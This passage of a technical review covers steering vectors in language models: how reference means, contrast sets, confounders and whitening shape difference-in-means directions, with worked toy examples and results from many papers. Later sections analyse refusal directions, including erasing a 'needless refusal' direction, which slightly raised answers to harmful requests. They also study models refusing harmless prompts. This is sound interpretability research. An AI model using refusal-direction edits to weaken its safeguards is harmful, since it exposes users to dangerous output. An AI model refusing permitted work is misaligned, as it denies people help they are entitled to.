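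The reference also has to be the same kind of input as the data being centred. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (Wybitul, Rando and colleagues, 2026) compares how one model represents words and pictures. It subtracts the mean over 100 baseline words from the text activations and the mean activation of a plain grey image from the picture activations. They note that without centring, the component that all words share dominates the cosine similarities. Subtracting the word mean from the picture activations would not have removed whatever component pictures share.

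*Sensing and Steering Stereotypes* (Cyberey, Ji and Evans, 2025) subtracts the mean activation of neutral prompts from the activations of female and male prompts. It asks a model which gender each sentence describes, and counts a prompt as neutral if the probabilities of "female" and "male" answers differ by at most 0.05. After the subtraction, it averages each gendered group with more weight on the more strongly gendered prompts, scales both averages to length 1, and takes their difference.

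Without the scaling to unit length, the neutral mean would cancel because both averages contain it, but with the scaling it affects the result. For example, if the neutral mean is (0, 0), the female mean (3, 1) and the male mean (−1, 1), the plain difference is (4, 0). The difference of the unit vectors is (1.66, −0.39), which points 13 degrees away from the plain difference.

They then used the vectors to remove gender bias, measured as the typical gap between the two probabilities. In Llama-3.1-8B, the gap fell from 0.65 to 0.32 with the new method and to 0.60 with an ordinary difference in means. The two methods tied in Qwen-1.8B, and the ordinary one left a slightly smaller gap in Ministral-8B (0.05 against 0.07). The new method also changes the weighting, and often the layer, so the improvement in Llama can't all be attributed to the neutral mean.

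The most direct evidence about the mean comes from a test in which Cyberey and colleagues applied the Qwen-1.8B vector to a new task, filling in missing pronouns. Projections onto the vector still correlated with the model's bias (0.82), but most were positive, which would mean that most sentences leaned female. The method subtracts each activation's projection, so it under-corrected sentences with a male bias, and steering harder didn't fix this. When they then subtracted the mean activation of a third of the new examples, more sentences had a bias near zero, though the direction had not changed. This fix treats the average new example as neutral, so it would set the zero point in the wrong place on a dataset where most sentences lean male.

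**The opposite class.** Jorgensen and colleagues suggest that subtracting an opposite, as in "Love" minus "Hate", already centres the vector, because both activations contain the offset, which the subtraction cancels. This works only for concepts that have an opposite, and fantasy has none. The resulting direction is also the sum of two differences, love minus neutral and neutral minus hate, so a text can score higher by being less hateful without being more loving. *EasySteer* (2025), a software framework for steering, accepts negative examples that are either opposite to the concept or independent of it, and the two options can give quite different directions.

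**The average of many class means.** Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotions. They averaged the model's activations from the 50th token of each story onwards, which excludes the massive activations at the first token. They then subtracted the mean across all emotions from each emotion's mean. Every emotion had the same topics, so the topics' effects cancel in the subtraction.

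Several variants of this recipe turn out to be the same thing. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (2026) compares each of eight emotions with the average of the other seven, leaving out the emotion itself. With $K$ classes of equal weight,

$$\mu_e - \frac{1}{K}\sum_j \mu_j = \frac{K-1}{K}\left(\mu_e - \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{j \neq e}\mu_j\right),$$

so including the emotion in the average leaves the direction unchanged and shortens it to seven eighths. The same reasoning covers *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, which subtracts the mean of a full dataset with the target examples still in it. If they make up a share $p$ of that mean, the direction shrinks to $1 - p$ of its length, and the paper rescales its vectors afterwards anyway. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) writes each scenario in six emotional versions and subtracts each scenario's own mean. When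 every scenario has all six versions, averaging over scenarios gives the same vectors as subtracting one overall mean. (*Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) also centres on the average of the class means, before a further step that uses covariance.)

The list of classes does matter. Adding ten hostile emotions to it would move the average towards hostility and push every vector, including the one for "calm", the other way. Because all the vectors would move by the same amount, the difference between "happy" and "sad" and the principal components of the whole set would stay the same. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, followed the Anthropic procedure on Gemma 2 27B and found that the first component explained 26.7% of the variance, against about 27% in Claude. This close match can't show that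 the reference mean was a good one, because principal component analysis first subtracts the mean of the vectors.

An average of emotions is not necessarily neutral. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* treats its six-emotion mean as a neutral baseline and cites its 91% steering success on held-out examples as support. But steering might also succeed with a somewhat emotional baseline, since a vector with a cosine similarity of 0.89 to the correct one could still steer well.

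Detection is more sensitive to the choice of mean. Sofroniew and colleagues measured their vectors on 12 chat prompts, including ones about an eviction notice and a break-in, and found the "loving" vector active on every one. They consider this consistent with Claude's tendency to respond with empathy. Since the reference mean came from stories, a constant difference between chats and stories could produce the same pattern. Measuring the vector on emotionally neutral chat prompts would help separate the two explanations.

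### Mixed and mismatched references

A clean comparison of these candidates would keep the target examples fixed and change only the reference mean. Bodin, Aubinais and colleagues (2026), in *Genesis Steering*, come at the problem from a different angle, by asking whether a model's own fine-tuning data make the best source for a refusal direction. Part of their answer is a formula for how far a mean moves when some of the examples come from the wrong source. If a share $\pi$ comes from the right distribution and the rest differ from it by $\mu_\varepsilon$ on average, the mean is off by $(1-\pi)\,\mu_\varepsilon$. A filter that keeps a share $t$ of the right examples and a share $q$ of the wrong ones reduces the error to

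$$\frac{(1-\pi)\,q}{\pi t + (1-\pi)\,q}\;\mu_\varepsilon ,$$

assuming that it doesn't shift the mean within either group. In the toy example, let half of the reference texts be off by (1, 0). The reference mean is then (10.5, 0), and the cosine is 0.89. A filter with $t = 0.8$ and $q = 0.1$ moves the mean to (10.11, 0) and raises the cosine to 0.99.

The filter has to pick out the right examples. Bodin and colleagues used scores that estimate whether an example was in a model's training data. These worked reasonably well on Tülu-3-8B, whose fine-tuning data are public. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which as far as anyone knows was not trained on any of the candidate datasets, the highest-scoring examples gave worse steering than a random selection.

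The paper's main experiment computed one refusal direction from each of seven safety datasets, using 128 requests with refusals and 128 with compliant answers. It measured the share of prompts on which at least one steering strength flipped the model's response, averaged over flips towards refusal and flips towards compliance.

| Dataset | In Tülu's fine-tuning data | Tülu-3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct |
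|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardMix | Yes | 0.990 | 0.960 |
| HH-RLHF | No | 0.977 | 0.935 |
| WildJailbreak | Yes | 0.956 | 0.907 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | No | 0.929 | 0.794 |
| CoCoNot, unused part | No | 0.928 | 0.887 |
| CoCoNot, used part | Yes | 0.924 | 0.867 |
| Do-Not-Answer | No | 0.730 | 0.667 |

Bodin and colleagues conclude that Tülu's own training data give stronger steering than external data. On Tülu, the average is 0.96 with its own data and 0.89 with external data, but the external average rises to 0.94 without Do-Not-Answer. The parts of CoCoNot used in training did about as well as the unused parts. The datasets also rank in nearly the same order on Llama, which wasn't trained on them. The datasets' own properties therefore probably matter more than whether the model was trained on them. Each swap replaced both the refused and the accepted requests, so the scores could reflect either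 group, or how closely the two groups match in everything besides refusal.

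## Contrast sets: what else differs between the two groups

Groups of examples chosen to differ in one concept usually differ in other ways too. In a safety dataset, the requests that a model should refuse are more dangerous than the ones it should accept, but they may also be shorter, ruder or more often about chemistry. The average activations of the two groups reflect all these differences, so subtracting one average from the other gives a direction that mixes them.

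### The direction as a weighted sum

Suppose that each property $j$ of a text adds a vector $f_j$ to the activation, on top of the offset and some noise. Let $p_j^+$ be the share of target examples with the property and $p_j^-$ the share of reference examples with it. The offset cancels, and the difference in means is

$$\mu_+ - \mu_- = \sum_j \left(p_j^+ - p_j^-\right) f_j .$$

The target concept has a weight of 1 if all the target examples show it and none of the reference examples do. Every other property has a weight equal to its imbalance between the groups, and is a confounder if that weight is not zero.

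In the toy example, the direction (2, 1) might combine a dishonesty vector, (0, 1), with part of a casual-wording vector, (4, 0). If casual wording appears in 75% of the dishonest answers and 25% of the honest ones, the imbalance is 0.5, so casual wording contributes (2, 0) and the direction's cosine similarity with the dishonesty vector is only 0.45. Reducing the imbalance to 0.05 gives (0.2, 1), with a cosine similarity of 0.98. But a slight imbalance in a feature the model represents strongly can distort the direction more than a large imbalance in a feature it represents weakly. If the casual-wording vector were ten times as long, for example, an imbalance of 0.05 would give (2, 1) again.

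Imbalances also arise by chance. If half of all texts have some property and a researcher draws $n$ texts at random for each group, the difference between the proportions of texts with that property in the two groups has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{1/(2n)}$. This is 0.1 for 50 texts per group and 0.05 for 200.

### Matched pairs

Matched pairs are the usual remedy. Both members of a pair share a question, say, and differ in the answer. Whatever the question contributes to the activation cancels, which leaves

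$$h_{+,i} - h_{-,i} = f + k + e_i ,$$

where $f$ is the target concept, $k$ is anything else that changes every time the concept does, and $e_i$ is peculiar to pair $i$. Averaging over many pairs shrinks $e_i$ towards zero but has no effect on $k$. In Natarajan and colleagues' detector, for example, $k$ comes from the two instructions.

Researchers can sometimes cancel part of $k$ by counterbalancing. If the pairs are multiple-choice questions ending in the letter A or B, and A marks the target answer in half of them, the letter contributes $+a$ to half of the differences and $-a$ to the other half. This works only if researchers know about the confounder in advance and the contributions are additive. If a model represents dishonesty about medicine differently from dishonesty about money, $f$ varies from pair to pair, and the average depends on the mix of topics.

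Braun (2025) points out in a master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, that re-pairing the same target and contrast examples leaves the vector unchanged, because the average of the differences equals the difference of the averages. Pairs help because they put the same questions in both groups, which balances every property of the questions exactly instead of only on average.

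A more sophisticated estimator doesn't remove $k$ either. Some researchers use the first principal component of the pairwise differences instead of their mean. Im and Li describe an idealised case where every pair differs by the same vector. That component doesn't exist there, because the differences have no variance. On seven behaviours in a 7-billion-parameter Llama chat model, the average probability of the target answer was 71% after steering with the difference in means, 56% with the weights of a trained classifier and 53% with the principal component.

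### A neuron with several meanings

An early warning about reference data came from *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), which used no contrast set. The study took one vector per sentence from the model's last layer and looked at the ten sentences with the highest value on a given coordinate, or neuron. For neuron 221, these sentences differed between datasets even though the model was the same. Among Quora questions, they asked about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they began with a date and reported an event. Among sentences from novels, they described characters pulling things out of briefcases and pockets.

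Other neurons, like neuron 221, showed more than one pattern, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron over four corpora. Two annotators looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were top-scoring or random. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the top-scoring sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions, but in only 14% of the sets of random sentences.

Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion mainly to two facts about BERT's activations. The four corpora occupy separate regions that a linear classifier can tell apart, and sentences that lie close together tend to be about similar things. The sentences furthest along any direction within one corpus are therefore often close together and share a theme, even if the direction has no particular meaning.

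They distinguish global concept directions, along which a concept becomes more common from any starting point, from dataset-level directions, which work only in the region that one dataset occupies. To look for both, they checked whether particular words become steadily more or less frequent along each neuron. This held for 27.0% of neuron–word pairs in the novels, 22.7% in the Wikipedia passages, and 7.4% in both. The trend had the same sign in both corpora for 5.9% of all pairs, about twice what one would expect if the corpora were unrelated. Global directions seem to exist, but most of the trends were local to one corpus.

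A difference in means has stronger support than a direction interpreted from its ten top-scoring sentences, because labels define what both ends should represent. But a contrast set is usually a single narrow corpus, and held-out examples from that corpus can't show whether the direction works elsewhere, so Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing on several datasets.

### Forty behaviours, two models

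By 2024, steering vectors had a good reputation, based mostly on average results. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) examined the vectors' effects on individual inputs. It used two models, Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat, and 40 datasets, most of them multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality and opinions. Each contrast pair contained the same question twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the other answer. The activations came from the position of the letter.

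To measure the effect, they compared logits, the raw scores that a model gives to candidate tokens before converting them into probabilities. For each question they computed

$$m = \text{logit}(y_+) - \text{logit}(y_-),$$

where $y_+$ is the letter that shows the behaviour. They then added the vector with multipliers from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line to $m$. Its slope is the steerability. A slope of 2 means that each additional copy of the vector raises the target answer's lead by 2, and a negative slope means that steering works backwards.

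The slopes varied widely within every dataset. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the questions, even though the average effect was positive or near zero.

Part of the reason was the answer format. Tan and colleagues had randomised which letter marked the target answer and, in datasets with yes/no answers, whether that answer was "Yes" or "No". This balanced the contrast sets, but the vectors still worked much better when the target answer was, for example, B or "Yes". The favoured letter varied between datasets. These two factors explained much of the variation between questions in some datasets but left most of it unexplained in others.

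A balanced set can still give a biased vector. Counterbalancing cancels the answer letters only to the extent that their contributions to the activations are equal and opposite, and it doesn't constrain how later layers process the vector. Suppose that steering raises the lead of the target answer by 0.5 because of the behaviour, and also raises the logit of A relative to B by 1 on every question. The lead then rises by 1.5 when A is the target and falls by 0.5 when B is. The average effect is still 0.5, even though half of the questions move the wrong way.

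The ranking of datasets by steerability was similar in the two models, with a rank correlation of 0.77, or 0.59 when the researchers changed the prompts between building the vector and using it. The vectors generally still worked after such changes, but their effect was weaker. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability is mostly a property of the dataset and not of the model. Two models are weak evidence for that, though later work on more models also suggests this. Each dataset also combines a behaviour, the questions that supply the contrast pairs, and the questions used for the test. A dataset could therefore score badly in both models because they represent the behaviour poorly or because its questions are badly written.

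### Seven formats for the same questions

One way to separate these explanations is to keep the behaviour and the questions fixed and change how the pairs present them. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, did this with Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 of the multiple-choice datasets. Each of their seven prompt formats used one or more of three elements: an answer letter at the end, an instruction that encourages or discourages the behaviour, and five worked examples that do the same. They built each vector from 250 pairs and tested it on 500 plain questions, which had the same layout for every format.

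All seven formats had a positive average effect, and none was clearly the best. With every format, the effect went the wrong way on roughly a third of the test questions. That share varied far more by dataset than by format, from 3% on one dataset to 50% on another.

Vectors from the same dataset often differed considerably between formats, with cosine similarities ranging from 0.07 to 0.86. Similarity was highest, between 0.61 and 0.86, among the three formats that combine an answer letter with an instruction, worked examples or both. It was lowest between formats with a letter and formats without one. Braun and colleagues attribute this to the model doing something different when it has just read an answer than when it is about to give one.

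How can nearly perpendicular vectors have the same effect? If the effect of steering is roughly linear, then for question $q$

$$\Delta m_q \approx \lambda\, g_q \cdot v ,$$

where $\lambda$ is the multiplier, $v$ is the vector and $g_q$ records how sensitive the answer to that question is to each coordinate. Only the part of $v$ along $g_q$ matters, and in a space of thousands of dimensions the rest of $v$ can be almost anything. Take two questions with sensitivities (0.6, 1) and (−0.6, 1). The vector (2, 1) changes their answers by 2.2 and −0.2, while the vector (−2, 1) changes them by −0.2 and 2.2. Both have an average effect of 1, although they have a cosine of −0.6 and fail on different questions.

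The thesis reports that the formats' effects were highly correlated across datasets, often above 0.8. Across individual questions the correlations were much weaker, and for the format with only the five worked examples they were often negative. Changing the contrast set can therefore leave the average score unchanged but change which inputs the intervention gets wrong, which may be what matters for a safety intervention.

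### Predicting which vectors will work

Braun found two properties of the training activations that predict, before any steering, whether a dataset will give a good vector.

Datasets whose pairs agreed more had larger effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way. Agreement is measured as the average cosine similarity between each pair's difference and the final vector. In the six datasets that steered best, the average shift in $m$ was between 2.12 and 3.15, and between 9.5% and 22.5% of questions moved the wrong way. In the six worst, about half of the questions moved the wrong way, and the average effect was negative with some prompt formats.

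Differences that disagree also cancel when a researcher averages them, so they give a short vector. The average length of the differences was about 2 times the length of the vector in the best datasets and more than 4 times in the worst. If all the differences have the same length $L$, which is roughly true within each dataset, then the agreement is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\Delta_i \cdot v}{L\,\lVert v\rVert} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{L\,\lVert v\rVert} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert}{L} ,$$

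because the differences $\Delta_i$ average to $v$. The ratios of 2 and 4 therefore correspond to cosines of 0.5 and 0.25. Even in the best datasets, only about a quarter of the squared length of a typical difference lies along the direction that the pairs share.

The other predictor is how well the two groups separate along the vector. Braun measures it with the discriminability index

$$d' = \frac{|m_+ - m_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac12(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}} ,$$

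where $m_\pm$ and $\sigma_\pm^2$ are the means and variances of the two groups' projections. In the toy example, the scores along (2, 1) have means of 22 and 27 and a variance of 17 in each group, so $d'$ is 1.21. A high $d'$ means that one constant shift can carry most of the reference activations over to where the target activations lie.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, put numbers on these relationships in six newer models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families, with 38 datasets on personas, truthfulness and safety. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

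$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert \mu_+ - \mu_-\rVert^2}{\operatorname{tr}\Sigma_+ + \operatorname{tr}\Sigma_-} ,$$

in which the trace $\operatorname{tr}\Sigma$ adds up a group's variances over all coordinates. Over all combinations of dataset and layer, its correlation with steerability was 0.76, and it ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models. Agreement among the pairs did almost as well, with 0.63 to 0.82. The correlation for the SNR was still 0.74 after controlling for the dataset, so the ratio also helps to choose a layer. A more elaborate geometric measure, the intrinsic dimension of the differences, predicted little.

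Vector length may explain some of this correlation. Steerability is a slope per copy of the vector, and a longer vector moves the logits further per copy. If the vectors keep their natural length, as in Tan and colleagues' method, greater length raises both the SNR and the slope. The share of questions that move the wrong way avoids this problem when the vector's effect is linear, because lengthening the vector then doesn't change the sign of its effect. Braun's two measures also predict that share.

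A more serious limitation is that neither agreement nor separation distinguishes the target concept from a confounder. To find out why the SNR works, Bhattarai and Alhanai generated artificial activations with a known target direction and many noise directions. The SNR closely tracked how well the difference in means recovered the target (a rank correlation of 0.91). But only the target differs systematically between their groups, so their construction has no counterpart to $k$. The toy example does, and the table compares its direction with balanced and with imbalanced wording, for the same spread within each group.

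| | Balanced wording | Imbalanced wording |
|---|---|---|
| Direction | (0, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Cosine with dishonesty | 1 | 0.45 |
| $d'$ | 1 | 1.21 |
| SNR | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The confounder makes the direction worse and both scores better.

Braun's comparison of formats seems to include a real example of this. When the pairs differed only in an answer letter, most datasets needed about 150 pairs to produce a vector with a cosine above 0.95 with the vector from 500 pairs. With an instruction and no letter, about 10 pairs were enough, because the pairs agreed much more closely. Yet these vectors steered no better. The most likely reason is that all the pairs in a dataset share the same two instructions, which add the same $k$ to every difference and so raise the agreement without improving the estimate of $f$. High agreement is therefore a poor guide when comparing formats, though it is useful when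 comparing datasets in the same format.

Braun takes the equal performance of the seven formats as evidence that the model's representation of some behaviours is not linear enough for a constant shift to work, and that better pairs won't help. The data fit this explanation, but all seven formats use the same questions, so the experiment can't rule out the questions as the cause of the problem.

### Directions that detect one way and steer the other

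Torop, Masoomi and Dy (2026), in *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors*, found directions that detect a concept in the reference data but reliably produce less of it when added to the model's activations.

They worked with attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, each of which computes its own output vector. For each head they took the difference in means between examples with and without the concept. They call a direction an inverted steering vector if it meets three conditions:

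- Its projections separate the two groups with a high AUROC, and the examples with the concept score higher.
- Steering has a large effect in the wrong direction. The size of the effect is the highest average concept score reached with a negative multiplier minus the lowest reached with a positive one.
- The concept score falls steadily as the multiplier rises, as measured by a rank correlation.

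In one head of Qwen 2.5 14B, the direction for wealth-seeking had an AUROC of 0.97. Among multipliers that left the model's output usable, the rank correlation between the multiplier and wealth-seeking answers was −1.

Tan and colleagues found a different problem. In their study, a vector worked on average but failed on a minority of inputs, and the worst vectors separated their groups poorly. Here the groups separate well, but the average effect is the opposite of the intended one. Torop and colleagues tested five concepts in Olmo 3 7B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, and found three such heads for each pairing of model and concept, 45 in all. Because they picked the strongest cases, their results show that inverted heads are easy to find but don't measure how common they are.

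It is unclear why this happens. One possibility is that a confounder reverses the vector's effect. In the linear approximation, the effect of steering is $g \cdot v$, and the way $v$ is constructed does not guarantee that this is positive. If $v$ is (2, 1) and later layers respond with $g$ = (−1, 1), the target part of the vector contributes +1 and the confounder contributes −2, for a total of −1. Another possibility is that a head is part of a mechanism that counteracts the concept when it appears.

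Checking the sign by generating and grading text for every head would be expensive, so Torop and colleagues developed a test that needs only forward passes. They steer one head with multiplier $\alpha$ and record what happens in a later head that also separates the groups well. If $\mu_{\text{later}}$ is the later head's own difference in means, and $a$ and $a_\alpha$ are its outputs without and with steering, the response is

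$$\kappa_\alpha = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(a_\alpha - a)\cdot \mu_{\text{later}}\right]}{\operatorname{sd}\left(a \cdot \mu_{\text{later}}\right)} .$$

$\kappa_\alpha$ is the average change in the later head's concept score, in units of that score's normal variation. They measure it for a range of multipliers $\alpha$, take the slope of $\kappa_\alpha$ against $\alpha$, and average the slopes over all suitable later heads. A negative average means that making the concept look more present in the steered head makes it look less present in the later heads. The inputs are questions without answers.

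This average distinguished 45 inverted vectors from 45 ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.91, and checking whether it was below zero gave the right answer in 82% of cases. Inference-time intervention, an established method, steers the heads with the best separation and assumes that all of them work in the expected direction. Reversing the heads with a negative average improved the result in 27 of 30 experiments, which covered promoting and suppressing five concepts in three models. The gains ranged from 0.9% to 138%, and all three failures were in Qwen.

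The test still depends on the contrast set, because the later heads' directions come from the same examples as the steered direction. If the same confounder affects all of these directions, a positive response could mean only that the confounder carries forward to the later heads. The results on generated text are better evidence that a positive response usually tracks the concept.

### Harmless requests that sound alarming

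The choice of reference examples matters for models that refuse too much. Some models decline harmless requests such as "how do I kill a Python process?" (which means stopping a program) because of the wording. The obvious way to find a direction that represents harmful requests is to contrast them with ordinary requests, but the two groups differ in vocabulary as well as in harm. If we treat harm and vocabulary as additive, the possible contrasts give the following directions.

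| Target | Reference | What the direction contains |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | Ordinary requests | Harm, alarming wording, the tendency to refuse |
| Alarming but harmless requests that the model refuses | Ordinary requests | Alarming wording, the tendency to refuse |
| Harmful requests | Alarming but harmless requests that the model refuses | Harm |

In *Surgical, Cheap, and Flexible*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) used the contrasts in the first two rows to reduce needless refusals. They took 128 requests of each kind, with the ordinary ones from Alpaca and the alarming but harmless ones from OR-Bench-Hard, a collection of safe prompts that models often refuse. Of the alarming requests, they kept only those the model tended to refuse. As expected from the table, the two directions overlapped, and erasing the unmodified direction for needless refusals also weakened the model's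 response to harmful requests.

They solved this by subtracting that direction's projection onto the harmful-request direction, then erasing what remained. If the first coordinate stands for harm and the second for alarming wording, the harmful-request direction is (1, 1) and the needless-refusal direction is (0, 1). The projection is (0.5, 0.5), and subtracting it leaves (−0.5, 0.5), which represents alarming wording without harm. The next table gives the percentage of test requests that each model answered.

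| Model | Alarming but harmless, before | After | Harmful, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 60.9 | 74.2 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Llama-3-8B | 27.3 | 47.6 | 3.1 | 6.1 |
| Llama-2-7B | 14.8 | 65.6 | 1.6 | 5.4 |
| Llama-2-13B | 5.5 | 26.7 | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| Llama-2-70B | 4.7 | 30.5 | 2.3 | 0.8 |

The harmful test set had 128 requests, so the largest rise, in Llama-2-7B, was about five more answers. Accuracy on general knowledge and reasoning tests changed by at most about a point. On a separate set of safe but alarming prompts from XSTest, which its creators wrote by hand, the share that Llama-2-7B answered rose from 13.6% to 42.4%. This improvement was smaller than the one on prompts from the collection that supplied the contrast set. Wang and colleagues also report that harder examples made better reference data. They found that removing the direction derived from the most challenging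 collection of alarming prompts had the least effect on proper refusals.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) isolates wording more directly by building its direction from matched harmful and neutral words instead of whole requests. It then scores each word in the vocabulary by how far that word shifts the model along the direction. Such a direction should contain little about the topics and formats of requests, but it would also miss a request that is dangerous as a whole but contains no alarming word.

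Steering a model to be more careful with a direction that mixes harm with a general tendency to refuse predictably makes it refuse more harmless prompts too. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compares directions for several categories of refusal, including safety, content policy and requests beyond the model's capabilities. Stronger steering with each direction raised refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts, though the rates rose faster for the safety and content-policy directions.

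Needless refusals may not share a single direction. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) reports that a common direction accounts for refusals of harmful requests, but that the directions for needless refusals depend on the task, such as translating a sensitive passage or judging the sentiment of an offensive one. A direction built from one collection of alarming prompts would then be an average over the tasks in that collection, and would help least with tasks missing from the collection.

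## Whitening: the covariance that sets the scale

The contrast set determines which two means a researcher subtracts. Many methods then rescale the difference using a covariance matrix, which may come from different text. Whitening is the full version of this rescaling. It transforms activations so that the reference data have equal variance in every direction.

### Subtract, decompose, divide

Start with reference activations that have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$. The first step subtracts $\mu$ from each activation. The second splits the covariance into

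$$\Sigma = U \Lambda U^\top .$$

The columns of $U$ are the eigenvectors, perpendicular directions along which the data vary without correlation. The diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ holds the eigenvalues, which are the variances along those directions. The third step divides an activation's component along each eigenvector by the square root of its eigenvalue. In one formula,

$$z = U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top (x-\mu) = \Sigma^{-1/2}(x-\mu),$$

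and the new covariance is $\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1/2} = I$, the identity matrix.

The final multiplication by $U$ converts the result back to the original coordinates. The method is called ZCA whitening with this step and PCA whitening without it. The results differ only by a rotation, so they give the same cosine similarities. In *Calibrating WEAT Against Anisotropy*, Ono, Ross and Saiki (2026) chose ZCA because no other whitening transformation has a smaller expected squared distance between the old and new vectors. PCA whitening makes it easy to drop dimensions. *On Representation Redundancy in Large-Scale Instruction Tuning Data Selection* (2026), for example, whitens text embeddings and keeps only the leading components.

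Two other corrections look similar but have different effects. Suppose both coordinates have a variance of 5 and their covariance is 4. The eigenvectors then point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with variances of 9 and 1. The table shows what happens to two deviations from the mean, each 1.4 standard deviations long.

| Operation | (3, 3) becomes | (1, −1) becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Standardising each coordinate | (1.34, 1.34) | (0.45, −0.45) |
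| Removing the top component | (0, 0) | (1, −1) |
| ZCA whitening | (1, 1) | (1, −1) |

Standardising leaves the imbalance in place, because the two coordinates already have the same variance and the imbalance comes from how they vary together. Removing the top component deletes a direction, whereas whitening keeps them all. However, whitening enlarges every direction with a variance below 1, including those where the variance is mostly noise.

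### Fisher's discriminant

Fisher's linear discriminant, from 1936, is the direction $w$ that best separates two groups relative to the spread within them. If $d$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma$ the covariance within the groups, it maximises

$$J(w) = \frac{(w\cdot d)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w} .$$

Substituting $u = \Sigma^{1/2}w$ turns this into $(u\cdot\Sigma^{-1/2}d)^2/\lVert u\rVert^2$, which is largest when $u$ points along $\Sigma^{-1/2}d$. Converting back gives

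$$w = \Sigma^{-1/2}u = \Sigma^{-1}d .$$

The score $w\cdot x$ equals $(\Sigma^{-1/2}d)\cdot(\Sigma^{-1/2}x)$, so Fisher's discriminant is just a difference in means applied in whitened space.

Let $d$ = (1, 1). If the reference data have variances of 100 and 1, then $w$ = (0.01, 1), and if the variances are 1 and 100, then $w$ = (1, 0.01). The contrast $d$ is the same in both cases, but the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.02, an angle of 89 degrees.

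The choice greatly affects detection. Suppose the true variances within both groups are 100 and 1, and scores are normally distributed.

| Covariance used | Direction | $d'$ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right one, (100, 1) | (0.01, 1) | 1.00 | 0.76 |
| None | (1, 1) | 0.20 | 0.56 |
| The wrong one, (1, 100) | (1, 0.01) | 0.10 | 0.53 |

Whitening with the wrong covariance is worse here than not whitening at all.

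How far whitening can turn a direction $d$ depends on the condition number $\kappa$ of the covariance $\Sigma$, which is its largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest. By Kantorovich's inequality, the cosine between $d$ and $\Sigma^{-1}d$ is at least $2\sqrt{\kappa}/(\kappa+1)$, which is 0.8 for $\kappa = 4$ and 0.2 for $\kappa = 100$. Pham and colleagues rely on the two directions staying close when $\kappa$ is moderate to justify judging steering vectors by a Fisher ratio. But a single massive coordinate, with a variance of 48,400 when the others have variances of 0.3, lowers the bound to 0.005, so the two directions could be nearly perpendicular.

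Whitening does not rotate $d$ when $d$ is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, because $\Sigma^{-1}$ then only rescales it. Bodin and colleagues prove that this happens on a model's fine-tuning data if the density of activations is elliptical and a plane perpendicular to one eigenvector separates the two classes. By symmetry, the difference in means then lies along that eigenvector. Whitening with the covariance of other text could still rotate it.

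### What counts as ordinary variation

Whitening shrinks whatever varies a lot in the reference data. Each choice of covariance therefore carries an assumption about which variation is irrelevant.

| Covariance of | What it treats as ordinary |
|---|---|
| One class | Differences among the target examples |
| All classes, each around its own mean (pooled within-class) | Differences among examples with the same label |
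| The whole dataset, ignoring labels | The same, plus the difference between the classes |
| A general corpus | Differences in topic, style and format across that corpus |
| The output vocabulary | Differences between tokens, with each token counted once |

Data from a single class are useful for deciding how hard to steer. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) picks the largest multiplier that keeps the steered activation consistent with the target class. It reduces the activations to fewer dimensions, then measures consistency with the Mahalanobis distance, the length of an activation after whitening with the target class's mean and covariance. A more varied target set should therefore permit stronger steering.

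Fisher's discriminant usually uses the pooled covariance. *Search for Truth from Reasoning* (2026) uses it to build a steering vector, adding the covariances of true and fallacious reasoning so that each class counts equally, however many examples it has.

Ignoring the labels sounds like a mistake, but it doesn't rotate the discriminant. If a share $p$ of the data belongs to one class, the total covariance is $\Sigma + p(1-p)\,dd^\top$, and

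$$\left(\Sigma + p(1-p)\,dd^\top\right)^{-1} d = \frac{\Sigma^{-1}d}{1 + p(1-p)\,d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d} .$$

The denominator is a single number, so only the length changes. Comparisons with other directions do change, however. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) measures the similarity between a reasoning direction $R$ and a safety direction $S$ with a whitened cosine,

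$$\cos_w(R,S) = \frac{R^\top\Sigma^{-1}S}{\sqrt{(R^\top\Sigma^{-1}R)(S^\top\Sigma^{-1}S)}} .$$

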